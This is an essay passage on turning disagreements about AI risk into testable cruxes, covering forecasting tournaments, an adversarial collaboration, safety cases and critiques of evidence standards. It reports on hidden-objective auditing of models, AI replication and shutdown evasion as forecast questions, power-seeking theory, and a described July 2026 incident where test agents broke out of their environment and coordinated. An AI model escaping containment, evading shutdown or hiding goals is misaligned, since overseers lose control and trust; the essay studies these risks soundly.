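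## Practices that keep discussion technical

People can often translate religious language into technical questions. Scott Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment* (November 2022) is a good text to practise on. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was spending a year at OpenAI, was replying to critics who called alignment an end-times religion. He joked that if it was one, it was now big enough to have split as Judaism did. He put Yudkowsky and MIRI in an "Orthodox" branch and himself and many academic and industry researchers in a "Reform" branch, then listed eight differences in doctrine.

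A LessWrong commenter objected that alignment is a matter of facts and predictions, not a religious discussion. The commenter added that the facts so far supported Yudkowsky, and another reader asked which of his predictions had come true. Agreeing that a dispute is factual does little to resolve it until people also agree on which facts would matter.

### From two camps to a list of cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. To find one, a reader can take a claim that has been called a doctrine, ignore that label, and ask what each side expects to see that the other doesn't.

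Aaronson wrote, for example, that the Orthodox mostly fear an AI that goes from looking harmless to plotting to kill everyone within hours or days, while Reformers fear a slow disaster that informed people can see coming decades ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied under the post that this was unfair because Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods as long as six months. Kokotajlo expected a few months to a few years, and he asked Aaronson for a number. By then they were disagreeing about a length of time, which they could discuss without the word "Orthodox".

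The table does the same for five of the differences, using Kokotajlo's corrections where he made them.

| Crux | "Orthodox" expectation | "Reform" expectation | Observation that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly does AI become dangerous? | Months to a few years | Decades, in plain view | Whether equal gains in ability take less and less time once AI does most AI research |
| Will there be warning signs? | A dangerous system behaves well until it can win | Yes, but people will fail to act on them | How often auditors find a harmful aim that someone has secretly trained into a model |
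| Do experiments on current systems help? | Not much, because the dangerous ones will be so different | They are one of the few sources of feedback | Whether a safety method still works, unchanged, on the next generation |
| Does an AI need physical resources and allies? | Yes, but a clever one can get them by persuasion or hacking | Yes, and getting them is hard | How often a model talks staff in a controlled trial into giving it access they should refuse |
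| Does misuse by people come first? | By about a year | Much earlier | The time between a model that could help someone kill on a mass scale and one that can carry out a long deception itself |

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second crux by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and couldn't see its weights or training data, did not. This mildly supports the Reform view, but the model wasn't capable enough to do much to hide its objective, and outsiders usually have only the fourth team's access.

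On the third crux, Kokotajlo reasonably asked in 2022 how studying the failures of DALL-E, an image generator, could show which methods would work on a deceptive agent. In slides for a talk the following May, Aaronson answered that a science needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong", and that alignment had lacked both until recently. Researchers now test agents that can break into another company's computers, so the systems they study are much closer to the ones they fear, though still far weaker.

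Not all eight differences can be restated as empirical questions. Aaronson thinks that winning broad public support for AI policy is close to a moral duty, and no experiment could show whether he is right. But most of the dispute is empirical. Truong and colleagues analyzed the Lex Fridman Podcast and concluded that people disagree about AI risk mainly over causes and forecasts rather than morals.

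### Defining the system

In many arguments about "AI", the two sides are thinking of different machines. In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they predicted that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did. Readers often treat it as the opposite of *AI 2027*. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They defined "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal at all.

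The second agreement is a weak one, because a machine that matches the best humans at adapting to anything is abnormal by definition. But the definition moved the argument to bottlenecks, which people can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build such a system in a laboratory, because it would need slow feedback from the real world, while *AI 2027* argues that automated AI research could produce one.

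The five also agreed on three points that don't depend on the definition: alignment is unsolved, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and no current system should have autonomous control of anything critical.

### Dated probabilities and scores

"There is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, an independent evaluator finds a model able to copy itself and evade shutdown" can be scored, unlike "AI is dangerous." Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 10% to an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, while someone who gave 50% scores 0.25, so the Brier score penalizes overconfidence heavily.

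The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments are good evidence that this kind of practice works over short periods. Some people, whom he called superforecasters, did consistently well, and brief training made ordinary forecasters more accurate. But in one large competition the average question was open for only 214 days. Tetlock and others have found that experts can beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some questions, but they are much less accurate than over two years, and nobody has a scored record for forecasts about 2100.

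AI progress has also surprised the forecasters with the best records. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a review that September found that the superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that later occurred. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, according to its authors' own grading.

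A single probability can also hide ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6. If you report only the midpoint, about 42%, you leave out that you haven't seen half the die. A forecaster who puts AI risk between 2% and 40% may be more honest than one who says 15%, although such a wide range is hard to score and doesn't help an official decide what to do.

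### Two months of structured disagreement

The most thorough trial of these practices combined them in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They did so because AI experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other about extinction in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the argument.

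The organisers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and other specialists whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They paid everyone by the hour. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

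Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These are the median answers:

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
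| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or another severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small convergence had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, and three of them credited governments' and the public's reaction to GPT-4, which had just come out. Yet in a survey at the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. They also nearly agreed that very capable AI is coming this century, but disagreed about how soon it would be in charge, whether it would acquire deadly goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

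To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty each one would be expected to remove. If p is the person's current estimate, c is the chance that the crux event happens, and q₁ and q₀ are their estimates if it does and doesn't, the share is:

[H(p) − c × H(q₁) − (1 − c) × H(q₀)] ÷ H(p)

Here H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. In one example, Alice puts the risk at 20% and gives a 35% chance that an AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the outcome would therefore reduce her uncertainty by about 2% on average, which is typical of the better cruxes for the concerned group.

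One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if an evaluator found it. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance and would become slightly less worried if it didn't happen. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly resembles this crux, because the agents got into systems outside their test. But OpenAI contained them once it knew, so the incident doesn't show that they could evade deactivation.

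Other cruxes mattered to only one side. A theoretical solution to alignment, endorsed by experts the concerned group chose, would cut that group's estimate from 25% to 2% but wouldn't change the skeptics' estimate. Skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems actually seeking power. Some popular topics, such as faster economic growth by 2030 or mandatory testing of models, didn't change either group's median estimate.

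The most informative question for each group, among those that would be settled by 2030, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants expected trusted colleagues to do so only if important new information turned up. A critic who compared this to a congregation waiting for its clergy would have to apply the comparison to the superforecasters too.

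### What careful discussion didn't achieve

Some of the failure to converge was to be expected. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because that alone would make their present estimate higher than 0.1%. The sample was also small, at 22 people, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions, and some questions were poorly worded. For instance, both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it changed neither group's median. One participant said such a demonstration would be too easy to produce.

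The result also appears outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of them came away with a better idea of when each theory holds.

In the AI study, eight weeks of polite discussion and precise questions made the participants' differences clear but did not resolve them. Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics thought had a poor record.

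Agreeing on a probability may matter less than it seems, though. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. Several skeptics considered themselves worried about AI.

At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor and others, including an *AI 2027* author, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, warns that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. If two worldviews make the same predictions about the next three years, the events of those years will do little to show which is right.

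The two camps said they would keep working on measurements that could distinguish between their views sooner. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed giving AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and having people study a few attempts closely. It argues that ordinary benchmarks can exaggerate what AI can do, because they use tidy tasks that a computer can grade, but can also understate it, because they allow too little time and money. The project is called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Such tests bear more directly on how quickly AI could automate real work than on whether it would turn against anyone.

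### Rules for forums

LessWrong's guidelines ask commenters to explain rather than persuade, to offer concrete models and predictions, and to say "oops" when they change their minds. The reasoning is that people trying to persuade have a motive to hide the weakest step of their argument, whereas explaining it requires showing that step, so readers can dispute it directly. Since 2022 the site has also let readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, so a useful objection can rank highly even if most readers reject it.

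Displaying a forum's rules affects how people behave. J. Nathan Matias (2019) randomly displayed the rules at the top of some of 2,190 discussions on a large science forum on Reddit. In those discussions, newcomers' comments were about eight percentage points more likely to comply, and more newcomers took part. The study didn't measure whether the comments were correct. To test the rule about explaining, LessWrong could show a reminder to a random half of its commenters, then ask raters who hadn't seen the reminders how many comments in each group named an observation that would be evidence against their own claims.

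### Cowen's demand for a model

In the spring of 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who feared AI had written a great deal without producing a mathematical model of how it would end humanity. Climate scientists had published many models, and he told those who feared AI to do the same and submit their work to peer-reviewed journals.

One reply was that Cowen had no model for his own optimism. Scott Alexander had already accused him of reasoning that because nobody knows what AI will do, it will be fine. Mowshowitz published a long list of cruxes, which shows why modeling is difficult in practice, since a model with dozens of uncertain inputs can produce almost any output.

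One step of the argument had peer-reviewed mathematics behind it. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that in many decision problems, keeping options open is best for most goals. In a simple case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, staying on has a three-in-four chance of being best. But the theorem concerns perfectly optimal behaviour, which trained networks don't achieve.

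Economists have since modeled the whole trade-off. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. If people's satisfaction rises steadily with each doubling of income, they should run the AI for about 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. The model is useful because it shows that two people with the same estimate of the danger can reasonably want opposite policies. But Jones assumes the 1% risk, which is the number Cowen wanted someone to derive.

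Cowen's demand, like peer review, is useful when it makes people write down their assumptions, and less so as a condition for being heard. Reviewers can disagree widely about which papers to accept. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Review is also slow. Rosenberg and colleagues ran their study in spring 2023, but the journal version cited in *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, is from 2025. By then, AI systems had passed several of the milestones that forecasters had been arguing about.

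### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every step. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) adapts the idea to AI and describes several kinds of argument a developer might make: that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one.

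Suppose a developer wants to test hacking agents, and its main claim is that the test can't harm anyone outside the company. That claim depends on three smaller ones: that the agents can't reach the internet, that they can't coordinate, and that staff would notice if they did. All three would have been false in July 2026. Each needs its own evidence, such as a report from people who spent two weeks trying to break out of the test environment. A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim instead of the developer's general attitude.

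A good safety case requires many test runs. If an agent misbehaves in none of n independent runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A clean record over 300 runs is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Even then, the result holds only if the agent couldn't tell that it was in a test.

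In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI company that has already announced its launch date could easily make the same mistakes, so someone with the power to stop the launch has to read its safety case.

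### When "technical" becomes a gate

All of these practices set conditions for being taken seriously, and whoever sets the conditions can make them impossible to meet. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI (according to Shapira in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*), thinks AI companies do this. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Stewart says they dismiss their critics' arguments as "theoretical" and define empirical evidence so narrowly that the only option left is to carry on and see what happens. He says they also reverse the burden of proof by asking for definitive proof that a project will destroy the world instead of showing that it won't.

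Stewart was responding to Amodei, who had written that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof". That is a fair reply to people who say doom is inevitable, because such a strong claim needs very strong support. But nobody has to prove that claim to justify slowing down. If a pause would halve the risk of a catastrophe 1,000 times as harmful as the pause, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.2%. Amodei accepts that an intelligent, persistent and poorly controllable AI is a plausible route to disaster, and he doesn't ask for a specific story of how it would happen. So Stewart's charge is too strong as a description of what Amodei believes. It is more convincing as a criticism of the essay for not specifying which observation would be enough to make a company stop.

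The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration show that people can distrust theory and still be open to evidence. They said in advance which findings would alarm them, and METR could make one of those findings without anybody getting hurt. However, another of their red flags was a pair of incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. A company that waited for those deaths before acting would be doing what Stewart describes.

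His objection also has a limit. If theory alone could stop a project, any clever argument might do so, including Thiel's about world government. Mowshowitz, who mostly sides with Stewart, grants that very costly measures need better evidence and wider agreement. A few rules would meet the objection without abolishing the gate:

- Before a test, the company writes down which result would stop the project and which would let it continue.
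- Someone who doesn't profit from the project judges the result.
- Cheap and reversible precautions need less evidence than expensive ones, and a good theoretical argument is enough to require a test.
- If nobody has run the test, the project waits.

Critics would also have to accept the first rule and say which results would lower their estimates. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made a similar commitment. They promised to publish the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them when a model gets close, which is why the second rule matters.

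Before a test, a company can agree to a modest rule that any contact between supposedly isolated agents ends it. The first message on an unauthorised board would then end the test, without anyone having to win an argument about extinction. At OpenAI in July 2026, this rule would have helped only if somebody had been watching for that message.
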